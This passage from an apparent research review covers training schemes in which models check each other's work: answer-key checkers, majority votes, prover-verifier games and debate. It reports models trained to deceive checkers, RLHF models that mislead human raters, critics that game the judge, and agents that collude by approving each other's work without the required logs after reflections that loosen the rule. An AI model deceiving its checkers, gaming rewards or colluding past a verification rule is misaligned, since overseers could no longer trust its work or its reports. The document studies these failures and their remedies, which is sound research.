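Joint training made the model a better solver even with no checker running afterwards. On two versions of LiveCodeBench, its single-attempt accuracy was 2.9 and 2.7 points higher than that of a solver trained alone, and on CodeContests it was 8.7 points higher. Both runs generated eight outputs per problem during training, but the joint run used four of them for checking, so it reached the higher accuracy with half as many attempts at solving.

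In another version, Singh and colleagues trained the checker on programs that the original model had written before training began. This version did worse on all three benchmarks than the one whose checker trained on fresh programs, which supports the idea that a checker needs to train on the solver's current mistakes.

### When a vote stands in for the key

In both of these systems, the checker loses reward for a false pass because the key or the tests expose it. Without a key or tests, the simplest substitute is a majority vote. *Self-Questioning Language Models* (Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues, 2025) starts with a single prompt that names a topic, such as three-digit arithmetic. A 3-billion-parameter model writes a problem as the proposer and attempts it four times as the solver. An attempt earns a reward of 1 if it matches the most common answer. The proposer earns 1 unless the attempts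 all agree or all differ.

The proposer has the same weights as the solver, so an answer key it wrote would be no more trustworthy than the solver's answers. For programming problems, it writes test cases instead, because testing a program is often easier than writing one.

The next table compares the vote with a reward that only checks whether the answer is in the right format.

| Training | Multiplication (%) | Linear equations (%) |
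|---|---|---|
| None | 79.1 | 44.0 |
| Reward for format | 82.6 | 55.3 |
| Reward for matching the majority | 94.8 | 60.0 |

On multiplication, most of the gain depends on the vote. On linear equations, learning the format accounts for about 11 points of the 16-point gain. The scores are averages of the best test score in each of three 100-step runs, so they wouldn't show a decline late in training.

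In one published example, the proposer wrote 384 ÷ (52 × 2) + 7³ − 111. The solver calculated 384 ÷ 104 as about 3.69, but kept only the 3 and answered 235 instead of about 235.69. If three of the four attempts dropped the decimals, they would earn the full reward and the correct attempt would earn nothing. Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues acknowledge that the method cannot correct a mistake that the model makes consistently.

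The vote here does the checker's job, and it changes whenever the solver does. Li, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap*, add a checker that learns. They train one model in both roles on mathematics problems without answers. The solver writes 64 answers to each problem, and the next step depends on the share that agree:

- If at least 60% agree, the majority answer becomes the label and trains both roles.
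- If 40% to 60% agree, the majority answer trains only the solver.
- If fewer than 40% agree, the checker tests the five most common answers, eight times each. Among those that pass more than half of their tests, the most common becomes the label. If none passes, the program skips the problem.

The checker sees the problem and a candidate answer, but not the reasoning behind the answer. It substitutes the answer back into the problem and looks for contradictions. Its reward penalizes passing a wrong answer more heavily than rejecting a correct one. Easy problems therefore give the checker fairly reliable practice before it decides the hard ones. But on the hard ones it also trains on labels it helped choose, which is circular.

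To test whether the checker needs to learn, Li, Shan and colleagues froze it while they trained the 4-billion-weight solver. Its error rate rose above 35%, whereas the learning checker's error rate fell close to zero. On AIME 2025, the results were:

| Version | Accuracy on one attempt (%) | At least one of 16 attempts right (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.8 | 31.6 |
| Frozen checker | 9.8 | 28.8 |
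| Learning checker | 18.2 | 47.0 |

Freezing the checker removed about four-fifths of the gain on single attempts. With 16 attempts, the model did slightly worse than before training.

The near-zero error rate is less convincing than these scores, because a checker that learns from majority labels can learn to agree with them without getting much better at finding mistakes. Even late in training, only about 70% of the labels were right. The checker's false positive ratio was still about 0.6, which could mean either that 60% of wrong candidates passed or that 60% of its remaining errors were false passes.

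The checker's benefit was also uneven. The full method gives the solver extra reward for unusually short or long solutions that reach the agreed answer, to keep its approaches varied. Without that extra reward, adding a learning checker raised accuracy on AIME 2025 from 8.5% to 13.5%, but lowered it from 47.1% to 45.4% on AMC, another set of competition problems, and from 36.1% to 35.3% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

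*CoVerRL* (2026) applies a similar filter to every problem. The model's checker judges a sample of the solutions that reached the majority answer, and neither the solver nor the checker role trains on the problem unless more than half of the verdicts are favourable. The checker also trains on the least common answer as an example of a wrong one, although on a hard problem that answer may be right.

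### A checker that nobody marks

*Multi-Agent Evolve* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a single 3-billion-weight model as proposer, solver and checker. The checker, called the Judge, scores each answer from 1 to 10 using a written rubric instead of an answer key or a vote. Any factual, logical or arithmetical error limits the score to 3. The Judge also scores the proposer's questions, and the program keeps only those that score at least 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1.

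Half of the solver's reward is the checker's score and half is for correct formatting. The proposer's reward gives equal weight to the question's quality, difficulty (one minus the solver's average score) and format. The checker is rewarded only for format. It earns 1 for giving exactly one score in the right tags, 0.5 for giving more than one, and 0 otherwise. It could score every answer 10 and still earn the maximum, so any improvement in its judgement must be a side effect of the rest of the training.

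The average score over 22 benchmarks rose from 55.33% to 59.87%. The researchers also switched off parts of the system one at a time.

| Version | Average score (%) |
|---|---|
| Untrained model | 55.33 |
| Full system | 59.87 |
| Checker not trained | 57.24 |
| Solver not trained | 57.79 |
| Proposer not trained | 57.90 |
| No filtering of questions | 56.15 |
| No format rewards | 59.44 |

Training the checker appears to add 2.6 points, more than training the solver does. This is surprising because the checker learns only where to put its score. Training might help by making more scores readable, since the program falls back on a neutral reward when it can't find one. If so, removing the format rewards should hurt about as much, because the checker has no other reward, but removing them lowered performance by only 0.4 points. Perhaps that version kept the checker's format reward, or the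 difference may be largely noise. Three of the 22 benchmarks account for more than 60% of the drop when the checker isn't trained.

In this system, using the checker to filter out bad questions mattered more than training it. Without the filtering, the average score fell by 3.7 points, the largest drop in the table.

### Pairs whose order is supposed to be known

In *J-Zero*, Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026) try to give the checker something real to learn from, even on tasks with no single correct answer, such as writing an email or planning a trip. Their proposer and solver are separate models that start from the same 4-billion-weight base. The checker is an 8-billion-weight reward model that reads a task and an answer and returns a number, J. The solver's reward rises with J, while the proposer's reward is higher for tasks on which the solver scores poorly.

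The checker learns from pairs of answers to the same task. Its own scores don't decide which answer counts as better. The order comes from how the models produced the answers:

- The solver's answer should beat the proposer's, because only the solver has practised answering.
- An answer assembled from solutions to three to five subtasks should beat the solver's direct answer, because the subtasks are easier.

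For each pair, training reduces

loss = −log σ( J(better) − J(worse) )

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). If the checker scores both answers equally, the loss is about 0.69, and it shrinks as the supposedly better answer pulls ahead. If the pair is the wrong way round, the same formula trains the checker to prefer the worse answer.

Chu and colleagues checked how often the assumed ranking was right by asking Claude Opus 4.8 to choose the better answer in each pair. They showed it each pair in both orders and dropped ties.

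| Answer assumed to be better | Wins in the first iteration (%) | Wins late in training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Solver's, over the proposer's | 87.9 | about 66 |
| Assembled from subtasks, over the direct answer | 21.1 | about 70 to 80 |

The assumption about subtasks was usually wrong at first. Assembled answers lost almost four times out of five and didn't win a majority until the fourth iteration. The solver probably has to handle subtasks reliably before splitting a task helps. The other kind of pair became less reliable as the proposer's tasks grew harder and both models struggled with them. The checker trains on equal numbers of each kind, so by this measure only about 55% of its labels were right in the first iteration, rising to about 70% late in training.

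Even with these noisy labels, training the checker helped. Chu and colleagues compared frozen and learning checkers of two sizes:

| Checker | Tasks with checkable answers | Open-ended tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Solver before training | 44.91 | 9.58 |
| 8 billion weights, frozen | 52.72 | 16.37 |
| 8 billion weights, learning | 54.38 | 20.81 |
| 3 billion weights, frozen | 52.06 | 19.58 |
| 3 billion weights, learning | 52.62 | 22.33 |

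With the larger checker, the frozen version still delivered about four-fifths of the gain on checkable tasks and three-fifths of the gain on open-ended ones. It kept pace with the learning checker for three iterations and then levelled off. Chu and colleagues suggest that the solver had reached the limit of what the frozen checker could tell apart. The fourth iteration is also when most of the subtask pairs became correct, so the learning checker may have pulled ahead partly because its training data improved.

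There is some direct evidence that the checker improved. On RM-Bench, a separate test in which reward models choose between answers, the checker's accuracy rose from 92.6% to 94.0%. It rose more, from 85.1% to 89.9%, on hard pairs, where the worse answer has the more elaborate style. This larger gain is useful because a checker that rewards style over substance is easy to exploit.

The paper describes J-Zero as learning from "zero data", but its checker begins as a reward model that other developers had trained on preference data curated partly by people. The gains also depend heavily on the solver. With Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, they were only 1.9 points on checkable tasks and 0.4 on open-ended ones.

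### What keeps the checker honest

These systems differ most in where the checker's lessons come from.

| System | What the checker learns from | What comes from outside |
|---|---|---|
| *RL Tango* | Whether its verdict agrees with the key | Answers to 455,000 problems |
| V1-PairRL (Singh and colleagues) | Whether its scores agree with the tests | Test cases for 24,000 problems |
| Test-time training (Li, Shan and colleagues) | Majority answers and answers it has accepted | 14,000 problems without answers |
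| Multi-Agent Evolve (Chen, Wang and colleagues) | The format of its own output | A rubric and, in the best run, 967 questions without answers |
| J-Zero (Chu and colleagues) | The assumed order of pairs | A ready-made reward model |
| Self-questioning (Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues) | No separate checker, only a vote | A topic and, for programs, a computer to run the tests |

The case for training the checker is fairly strong when an answer key or a set of tests can grade its judgments. Without either, the evidence still favors training, since every experiment here that stopped the checker from learning ended with a lower average score. But those checkers were mostly small models with obvious room to improve, and none of the experiments tried a much stronger checker that stays frozen. In J-Zero, a larger frozen checker wasn't reliably better than a smaller one, so size alone may not be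 enough.

It is harder to judge whether improvement lasts without an outside reference, because the runs are short. J-Zero improved through all ten iterations, but that is only 150 solver updates. Multi-Agent Evolve kept improving for just over 250 steps. Both runs are much shorter than the 846 steps of the model that learned to answer 0. Steps vary in size between systems, so the comparison is rough, but neither result rules out a later collapse.

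Training on majority votes alone has produced the worst results. In tests by Li, Shan and colleagues, a 4-billion-parameter model trained this way finished at 3.3% on AIME 2025, less than half its starting accuracy. Late in training, only about 40% of its rewards were correct, compared with about 80% when a learning checker filtered the hard problems. In tests by Chu and colleagues, the performance of R-Zero, which also relies on votes, peaked after two iterations.

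The learning checker probably did better than the vote because substituting an answer into a mathematics problem tests it against something the solver didn't write. A factual question usually doesn't allow this kind of test. Nothing in "When did the bridge open?" rules out 1923, so the checker has to test the answer against the documents.

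## Why do some designs add a role that tries to deceive the checker?

A checker trained on a solver's mistakes learns only from the mistakes the solver happens to make. If the solver is rewarded for being right, most of these are accidental, and the checker may learn to recognise the untidy working that often surrounds them. It could then accept a wrong solution that is tidy and confidently written. Training the two together can even make mistakes easier to spot, as in the empty solution loop that Singh and colleagues describe.

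Persuasive wrong answers can appear even when nobody asks for them. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) examined models trained to produce answers that people rate highly. Approval rose in every test, but correctness barely improved. People's error rate in judging the models' programs rose from 31.3% to 45.7%.

Some designers therefore add an adversary, a role that earns reward when the checker accepts a wrong answer. The checker then trains on the answers that fooled it. Search self-play uses a different kind of competition, in which the proposer tries to stump the solver.

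### A helpful solver and a sneaky one

The idea comes from interactive proofs, a branch of complexity theory in which a weak checker questions a powerful solver that may be dishonest. Anil and colleagues turned it into a training game for neural networks in 2021, and Kirchner and colleagues adapted the game to language models in 2024. They wanted two properties:

- **Completeness:** the helpful solver answers every problem correctly, and the checker accepts its solutions.
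- **Soundness:** the checker rejects every wrong solution that a solver of the same kind could write.

They prove that an idealized version of the game has both properties at equilibrium. The proof assumes that the solver can be any function from problems to solutions, so they aimed only for an approximation with real models.

Their experiments used GPT-4-family models and grade-school mathematics problems with known answers. In the main experiment, the checker had about a thousandth of the solver's pretraining compute. Each round had two phases:

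1. The checker starts from its original weights and learns to score correct solutions above wrong ones. Its examples come from the original solver and the solvers of earlier rounds, with equal numbers of correct and wrong solutions.
2. The solver also starts from its original weights. Its prompt tells it to be either helpful or sneaky, with equal probability, and PPO trains it against the new checker.

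The sneaky solver's successes then join the next checker's training examples. The checker never learns which role wrote a solution.

To set the solver's reward, the program takes the checker's score for a solution and subtracts the average score for that problem and role. If v is the result,

reward = v if v > 0 and the solution fits the role

reward = −v if v > 0 and the solution doesn't fit the role

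reward = −1 if v ≤ 0

A correct solution fits the helpful role, and a wrong one fits the sneaky role. When v is 0.6, the helpful solver gains 0.6 for a correct solution and the sneaky solver loses 0.6 for one. The helpful solver loses a full point if its solution is correct but unconvincing, so the reward depends first on being convincing.

Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward that put correctness first, giving the checker's score to any solution whose correctness fitted the role and a fixed penalty to any other. The two roles then wrote in such different styles that a very small classifier could tell them apart throughout training. A checker can then succeed by recognising the style, without learning to find errors. Under the main reward, the classifier could separate the roles by the end of the first round but was close to guessing in the last round.

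The sneaky solver's errors also became subtler. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), a summary of the work, gives an example in which Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so the father is 45. In round 1, the sneaky solver correctly gave Shawna's age as 9, then wrote that 5 times 9 is 36. In round 3, it gave Shawna's age as 3 × 5 = 15 and her father's as 5 × 15 = 75. The round 3 arithmetic is right, so a reader has to compare the solution with the problem to find the mistake.

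### Stronger attacks, human readers and the size of the checker

The sneaky solver needed more and more training steps to fool each new checker. This might have been only because it shared weights with the helpful solver, so Kirchner and colleagues also trained separate attackers that were always sneaky, using three different rewards. After the initial round, no attack succeeded within 8,000 steps against checkers with a hundredth of the solver's compute. Checkers with a thousandth of the solver's compute remained vulnerable to two of the three attacks until round 4.

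This is good evidence of progress, but it covers only the attacks they tried. The results provide neither a guarantee against every possible solver strategy nor a limit on the average error over a set of tasks, which Zhang and colleagues distinguish from each other.

Kirchner and colleagues tested whether people could follow the solutions by giving 75 raters 45 seconds to judge each one, and collected nearly 16,000 judgements. A solver trained only for correctness learned to solve each problem in several ways within one text, and its writing later became largely unintelligible. According to OpenAI, raters made nearly twice as many errors on these highly optimized solutions as on less optimized ones. By the end of the game, by contrast, raters judged the helpful solver's work about as accurately as they had judged the original model's, although the solver had become much better at mathematics.

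Kirchner and colleagues also report that people found it harder to judge the sneaky solutions from later rounds. That result is weaker because it comes from a pilot study with ten raters. They saw the rounds in order over a month, so fatigue could have lowered their accuracy in the later ones.

Another experiment suggests that the checker can improve without a deceiver. The solver had no assigned role and was rewarded only by the checker's score, and each round ran until fewer than 20% of its answers were correct. The next checker then trained on a labelled mixture of the solver's solutions. Here too, the solver generally took longer to exploit later checkers, though they didn't always resist other kinds of attack better. So part of the benefit comes from labelling the answers that fooled a checker and training the next one on them. People didn't get better at judging this solver's work,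 but that finding comes from the same flawed pilot.

The game's outcome also depended on the checker's size. Training went similarly when the checker had between a thousandth and about a sixtieth of the solver's compute. With a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and the solver wrote repetitive nonsense. With equal compute, the solver was accurate but hard to read, and the checker didn't become more robust from round to round.

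Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a very small checker may be unable to check the work, while a sneaky solver can easily predict the mistakes of a checker like itself. However, they tuned the mixture of training examples only for the checker with a thousandth of the compute, so checkers of other sizes might do better with a different mixture. *Trust but Verify: Prover-Verifier Deliberation for Selective LLM Prediction* gives some independent evidence that a checker can be too weak. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions, its untrained checker lacked the necessary knowledge and its verdicts fell to near chance.

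### Does checkable writing have to cost accuracy?

The helpful solver gained only about half as much accuracy as a solver trained for correctness alone. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a legibility tax. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee put the accuracies at about 60% for the helpful solver and 80% for the solver trained only for correctness.

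One likely cause is that the solver has to use the same text to find the answer and to convince a weak checker. A solver that reaches the right answer by a route the checker can't follow loses a point, just as it would for an unconvincing wrong answer. Training therefore discourages some reasoning that works.

Kirchner and colleagues suggested giving the two jobs to separate models, and Kim and Lee tried it. They first trained a solver for correctness and froze it. Then they played a new game with three roles:

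- The faithful translator receives the problem and the solver's solution, and rewrites the solution in clear steps without changing the answer.
- The sneaky translator also receives the true answer, and writes a convincing solution that ends in a different one.
- The checker receives the problem and one rewritten solution, and estimates the probability that its answer is correct.

The sneaky translator gets the true answer so that it doesn't have to solve the problem just to avoid being right. The program compares the checker's scores for four rewrites at a time and rescales them to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. With v as the rescaled score, the rewards are:

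| Rewrite | Faithful translator | Sneaky translator |
|---|---|---|
| Breaks the role's rule about the answer | −2 | −2 |
| Follows the rule, v at or below 0 | −2 | −2 |
| Follows the rule, v above 0, solver was right | v | v |
| Follows the rule, v above 0, solver was wrong | −v | v |

The −v term presumably discourages the faithful translator from making the solver's mistakes convincing, but it is a weak deterrent. Among four rewrites, v can't exceed about 1.7, so a convincing rewrite of a wrong answer always loses less than an unconvincing one, which loses 2.

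The solver answered 57.0% of 1,024 test problems correctly, and the translated solutions were correct on 56.9%. A model trained in Kim and Lee's version of the ordinary game scored 22.3%. The translator kept the solver's answer in 99.8% of cases, which is unsurprising because its prompt included that answer and an instruction to end with it.

It is unclear whether translation made the solutions easier to check. The sneaky translator took longer to fool the checker in the second round than in the first, and Kim and Lee observed that the faithful translations became shorter and more structured. But they didn't test the translations on people, and one of their examples shows why shorter text may not be easier to check. In the example, a library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, so the total is 168. After eight rounds, the faithful translator calculated 126 for today and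 gave 168 as the answer without showing the addition. The sneaky translator wrote the same two steps but gave 126. The solutions differ in substance only in their last line, so a checker has to do the missing addition itself.

The comparison with the ordinary game is also uncertain. The solver in that game could not reason before writing its proof, and Kim and Lee acknowledge that this could be another main cause of its low accuracy. They used one dataset and old, small models, with a checker about a fifth of the solver's size. Their results show that a translator can preserve accuracy, but they have not yet shown that people can check its work more easily.

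### Hiding the error in a single step

Other designs have the adversary corrupt a single step, which gives the checker more precise practice than judging a whole solution would. *SPC* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter model. One turns a correct step into a wrong one, and the other judges the step. The winner gets a reward of 1 and the loser gets −1.

To test each altered step without human labels, a model tries several times to finish the problem from the original step and from the altered one. The altered step counts as wrong only if the model succeeds at least 75% of the time from the original and never from the altered version. This test is strict, but it excludes errors that the model can recover from.

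After two rounds, the checker's average score on ProcessBench rose from 70.8% to 77.7%. The improvement depended on the adversary and checker being reasonably well matched. In the second round, the adversary fooled the newest checker only 13.2% of the time, and adding examples from those games lowered the checker's score from 76.8% to 72.0%. The same adversary fooled the previous checker 32.5% of the time, and using examples from those games instead raised the score to 77.7%.

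Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, ran a similar game using reference solutions. They used their checker to guide four other models through mathematics problems and reported an average gain of 3.4 points over the best checker trained without an adversary, though a plain average of their individual scores gives a gain of about 2.3 points.

Juneja and colleagues' checker still accepted misapplied theorems, such as an alternating series test used on a series that doesn't alternate. They suspect that the adversary struggled to invent such errors. If so, an adversary prepares a checker only for deceptions it can produce.

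The deceiver can also target the solver. In *Improving Rationality in the Reasoning Process of Language Models through Self-playing Game* (2025), a misleading critic falsely claims that a correct solution contains an error, and the solver earns reward for keeping its answer.

### An opponent that needs no answer key

All these games need known answers during training, because a program can't reward successful deception unless it can check that the answer was wrong. Debate doesn't need known answers because it rewards whichever side wins.

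In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) had a solver write solutions to mathematics problems and a critic with the same weights argue against them. A weaker, frozen judge read the solution and the criticism and voted eight times. If six of the eight votes favoured the solver, the solver earned a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results.

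Without a critic, the solver's reward rose while its accuracy fell and the judge's verdicts became less reliable. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7% with a critic and 72.6% without one, compared with 77.3% for a solver trained on the true answers. The gain in peak accuracy is small, but avoiding the later decline matters more, because without an answer key nobody would know when to stop training.

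The critic also earns reward for persuading the judge to reject a correct solution. In early runs, it won almost every debate by writing at length. Limiting it to 150 words stopped this but left it less room to explain a real flaw. Kenton and colleagues think that without such limits "hacking the judge is probably the default result". They cite a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, where accuracy improved but the critic learned to win with spurious objections. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) still lists judge exploitation as an open challenge.

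### What an adversary adds to cooperation

Blinding keeps a persuasive argument away from the checker, while an adversary gives a checker that has to read the argument practice at resisting a bad one. The designs therefore expose different false passes:

| Design | False passes it can expose | False passes likely to remain |
|---|---|---|
| MARCH | Figures that the solver misread but the checker reads correctly | Misreadings that both roles share, and claims that no question tests |
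| Prover-verifier game | Convincing solutions with wrong answers | Bad reasoning that reaches the right answer |
| Decoupled game | Convincing rewrites with wrong answers | Rewrites that keep the right answer but justify it badly |
| Step-level games | Single wrong steps in otherwise sound work | Kinds of error that the adversary can't invent |
| Debate | Flaws that the critic can explain to the judge | Flaws that the critic misses or the judge can't follow |

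An adversary has drawbacks that a cooperative design avoids. In Kirchner and colleagues' game, the solver spends half its practice producing wrong solutions. The helpful solver's accuracy also fell towards the end of each round, perhaps because it shares weights with the sneaky one. In debate, Kenton and colleagues had to cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep training stable, and only about half of each batch trained the solver to write solutions.

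The answer key, rather than the adversary by itself, exposes mistakes that the solver and checker share, whether or not any agent meant to deceive.

MARCH has no answer key, so it couldn't directly reward a deceptive solver. Researchers could instead plant errors in a small set of documents with known contents. An adversary would write questions with false assumptions, like the one about workers who died in a bridge fire, and earn a reward when the checker gave a number instead of replying "Cannot answer". This would train the checker to handle misleading questions. Li and colleagues don't report testing such a role.

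## Can agents that check each other come to approve work without evidence?

In most of the designs so far, the designer decides what the checker sees. In peer verification, each agent also reviews the other's work and has to get its evidence from the agent under review. If the evidence doesn't arrive, the reviewer can still approve the work, and an ordinary reward for correct verdicts encourages it to do so.

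Luo and colleagues study this problem in a game that Shi, Zhang and Yang designed earlier in 2026. One model plays both agents over ten episodes. Each episode has five steps:

1. Each agent does its own task, such as deciding whether a piece of code has a bug, and a program logs every tool call it makes.
2. The agents exchange five rounds of messages.
3. Each agent accepts or rejects the other's work. The rule allows it to accept only if it has received the other's complete log.
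4. Both agents see a shared score, with 10 points for each verdict that matches whether the work was correct, and a note on which verdicts were wrong.
5. Each agent writes a private reflection, which stays in its memory along with the earlier episodes.

In the main version, each message can hold only 200 characters, so five rounds carry about 1,000. A log typically has 3,000 to 17,000 characters, so the complete log never arrives and the rule always requires a rejection. The agents follow the rule at first, but over several episodes both drift towards accepting without the log. The researchers call this collusion, although it requires no secret plan.

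### Why accepting unseen work pays

Suppose the other agent's work is correct with probability p and the reviewer hasn't seen the log. Its verdict earns, on average,

accept: 10p

reject: 10(1 − p)

Accepting scores higher on average whenever the work is more likely to be right than wrong. The model that Luo and colleagues trained, Qwen3.6-27B, gets about 87% of its tasks right, so accepting averages 8.7 points and rejecting 1.3. An agent that rejects, as the rule requires, therefore has most of its verdicts marked wrong. After one such episode, an agent wrote that it should interpret the rule as needing "sufficient evidence", and in the next episode it accepted.

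An obvious remedy is an extra penalty for accepting faulty work. Let a right verdict earn 1 and a wrong one −1, with a further loss of λ if the wrong verdict was an acceptance. The averages become

accept: p − (1 − p)(1 + λ)

reject: (1 − p) − p

Rejecting pays more only if

λ > (4p − 2) / (1 − p)

| Chance that the work is correct | Penalty needed |
|---|---|
| 70% | 2.7 |
| 87% | 11.4 |
| 95% | 36 |
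| 99% | 196 |

As agents improve, faulty work becomes rarer, so the penalty for approving it has to outweigh more rewarded approvals. No fixed penalty is large enough for every fault rate, and the rate can change during training. A very large penalty also makes training noisy, because a few rare failures dominate the signal.

Zhao, Chen and Zhou (2024), in *It Takes Two*, discuss a similar problem in blockchains called the verifier's dilemma. If checking costs k, a checker earns B for catching a cheat, and a share ε of the work is dishonest, then checking gains εB − k on average. This is negative when ε is below k/B, so a system that deters nearly all cheating also removes the reason to check. One remedy they discuss is planting errors at a known rate so that there is always something to find.

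### Rewarding the verdict alone

A checker can learn to skip the evidence even when it works alone. *Beyond the Verdict* (2026) describes a code checker rewarded only for reaching the right verdict. Its reward rose during training, but its accuracy on separate examples stayed between 56% and 58%, and its average number of tool calls fell from 4.9 to below one. Because 85% of the training programs were wrong, the checker could have been right 85% of the time by rejecting everything. *SCI-Verifier* (2025) removes this shortcut by training on equal numbers of right and wrong examples. Under the full reward in *Beyond the Verdict*, the checker earns the bulk of the reward for most rejections only by supplying a valid input that makes the program fail.

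Arunkumar and colleagues found a different problem with a reward that checked only whether the model had correctly stated that a request was allowed or blocked, and ignored its reasons. Nearly every attempt passed, so the model learned nothing from 137 of 150 training steps, and the true quality of its explanations fell from 0.731 to 0.714, whereas the exact reward had raised it.

### Changing the reward after the habit has formed

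A penalty could also apply to every acceptance without the log, whether or not the work is correct. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) tested this on agents that had already begun to accept unseen work. The experiment used a shorter version of the game with three models. Once a pair had accepted each other's work in two episodes, Cahyono saved its history and continued from that point under different conditions, with 15 pairs per model. The table shows the share of later episodes in which both agents accepted without the log.

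| Change | GPT-6-Luna (%) | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (%) | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83 | 100 | 100 |
| Notice that rewards have stopped | 56 | 100 | 97 |
| 10-point penalty, unexplained | 66 | 100 | 98 |
| 10-point penalty with a message naming the violation | 19 | 82 | 86 |
| Rewards stopped and memory wiped | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The unexplained penalty had no statistically significant effect. One reason may be that it only cancels the 10 points for a correct acceptance. If the work is correct, accepting and rejecting then both earn nothing, so the agents had little chance to learn in the test's four episodes that rejecting was better.

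The reward seems to start the habit of approving work without evidence, and the agents' memory then sustains it. Pairs that received no reward never accepted. But Cahyono selected pairs that had formed the habit within ten episodes, and slower pairs might give it up more easily.

The most useful remedy was to let the agents send complete logs, which made the rule possible to follow. They then accepted only 2 of 135 pieces of work that Cahyono had deliberately made faulty.

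### Paying for verdicts backed by evidence

PROVE leaves the agents' memory and the game's misleading feedback in place and trains the model with a separate reward. A program removes the spaces from the log, cuts it into 50-character pieces and looks for them in the other agent's messages. If at least 99% of the pieces appear there exactly, the log counts as received. The verdict then earns:

| Situation | Accept | Reject |
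|---|---|---|
| Log received, work correct | +1 | −1 |
| Log received, work faulty | −1 | +1 |
| Log not received | −1 | 0 |

Without the log, rejecting earns 0 and accepting earns −1 whether or not the work is correct. Rejecting is therefore better for every value of p, and nobody has to tune a penalty.

A correct verdict made with the log earns 1, and rejecting work unseen earns 0. A reviewer that judges logs correctly with probability a averages 2a − 1, so it does better by obtaining and judging the log than by rejecting unseen if it is right more than half the time. Obtaining the log and rejecting regardless averages 1 − 2p, or −0.74 when p is 0.87. When the log is available, a reasonably competent reviewer therefore does better by checking honestly than by rejecting everything.

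However, the reward doesn't require the reviewer to read the log. Once the log has arrived, accepting the work without reading it gives an average reward of 2p − 1, or +0.74. Reading it gives a higher average reward only if the reviewer is then right more than 87% of the time. Planted errors would help here too, because if half the work in training were faulty, accepting everything would average zero.

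### Credit for each message and reflection

An episode contains many model calls besides the verdict, and Luo and colleagues reward each kind for the result it most directly affects:

- A verdict earns its own reward from the table.
- A message earns the average of the two agents' verdict rewards, because it can affect what both of them are able to check.
- A reflection earns the reward for the same agent's next verdict. The last reflection has no later verdict, so it isn't trained.
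- Each call made while solving a task earns 1 if the agent's own answer is correct and −1 if it isn't.

The model plays each sequence of tasks four times, and GRPO compares each call with the corresponding call in the other three runs. Suppose an agent accepts without the log in the second episode of one run and rejects in the others. The rewards are −1, 0, 0 and 0, so the acceptance gets an advantage of about −1.73 and each rejection about +0.58. A single score for the whole run could reinforce a bad acceptance if the other runs contained more of them. If all four runs accept without the log, the model learns nothing from that verdict because the rewards are equal.

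The agents are rewarded for solving tasks because the same weights do the work and review it. Luo and colleagues compared versions with and without this reward after four updates, using six-episode games. Task success was 86.7% with the reward, 80.8% without it, and 85.8% for the untrained model. The agents colluded in 8.3% of episodes with the reward, 25.0% without it, and 43.3% before training. Training only the reviewing side therefore seems to have made the model's own work worse, although the comparison covers only one run of each version.

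### Collusion nearly disappears when the log can't arrive

The full training took 12 updates on 192 six-episode games. The next table shows how often both agents accepted without the log on ten task sequences kept out of training.

| Test | Untrained (%) | Trained (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original game, ten episodes | 65.0 | 1.0 |
| Reworded rule, six episodes | 51.7 | 0.0 |
| 100 characters per message, six episodes | 40.0 | 0.0 |
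| 400 characters per message, six episodes | 51.7 | 1.7 |

The drop from 65.0% to 1.0% was from 65 episodes to one. The share of individual verdicts that accepted without the log also fell, from 72.5% to 5.5%, so the drop isn't due to only one agent holding out. The effect lasted beyond the six episodes used in training. In the last four episodes of the longer game, the untrained agents colluded 97.5% of the time and the trained agents 2.5%.

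Task success was 87.0% before training and 86.5% after. The confidence interval for the change runs from a loss of 5.2 points to a gain of 4.0, so a modest loss is still possible.

The trained agent also rarely accepted work without the log when its partner was untrained. It did so in 8.5% of its verdicts, compared with 69.0% of the partner's. The trained agent's behavior therefore doesn't depend on its partner behaving the same way, and the partner doesn't adopt it.

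Training made the agents less likely to loosen the rule after being marked wrong. Untrained agents wrote a reflection that loosened it 78% of the time, and then accepted without the log in 72% of the next episodes. For trained agents, the figures were 32% and 9%. The keyword search used to identify these reflections may have missed some that used other wording.

Following the rule made the verdicts much less accurate. The published percentages imply that the share of verdicts matching the true quality of the work fell from 64.5% to 17.5%, because the trained agents also rejected nearly all correct work. Rejecting so much may be the right choice when a wrong approval is dangerous, but it does little to show which work is good.

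### The gains are smaller when the log can be sent

Luo and colleagues also ran the ten sequences with enough room to send the logs. Trained agents accepted 92.3% of the work that came with a complete log, about the same as before training (92.0%), so they hadn't simply learned to reject work. Correct acceptances backed by a complete log rose from 40.5% to 50.5% of verdicts, partly because trained agents sent their logs more often.

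But they also accepted most of the work that came without a complete log. The percentages work out to 66 acceptances in 83 such cases, compared with 95 in 100 before training. Some of these logs were incomplete only on a technicality. In about 24 of the 66 cases, the whole log had arrived in a slightly different text format, and in another 18 at least 90% of it had. In the remaining 24 or so, more than 10% of the log was missing.

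The model may have learned partly to treat a tight message limit as a signal to reject. The tests with a reworded rule and different limits can't rule this out, because the log never arrived in any of them. A better test would set a high message limit and have the other agent withhold part of its log.

In this version, trained agents were also not much better at spotting faulty work. The published figures imply that they accepted 15 of 28 faulty pieces, compared with 18 of 26 before training. In seven of those 15 cases, the complete log had arrived. The paper reports that the share of faulty work rejected rose from 25.0% to 70.4% across both versions, but most of that increase comes from the version in which the agents reject nearly everything.

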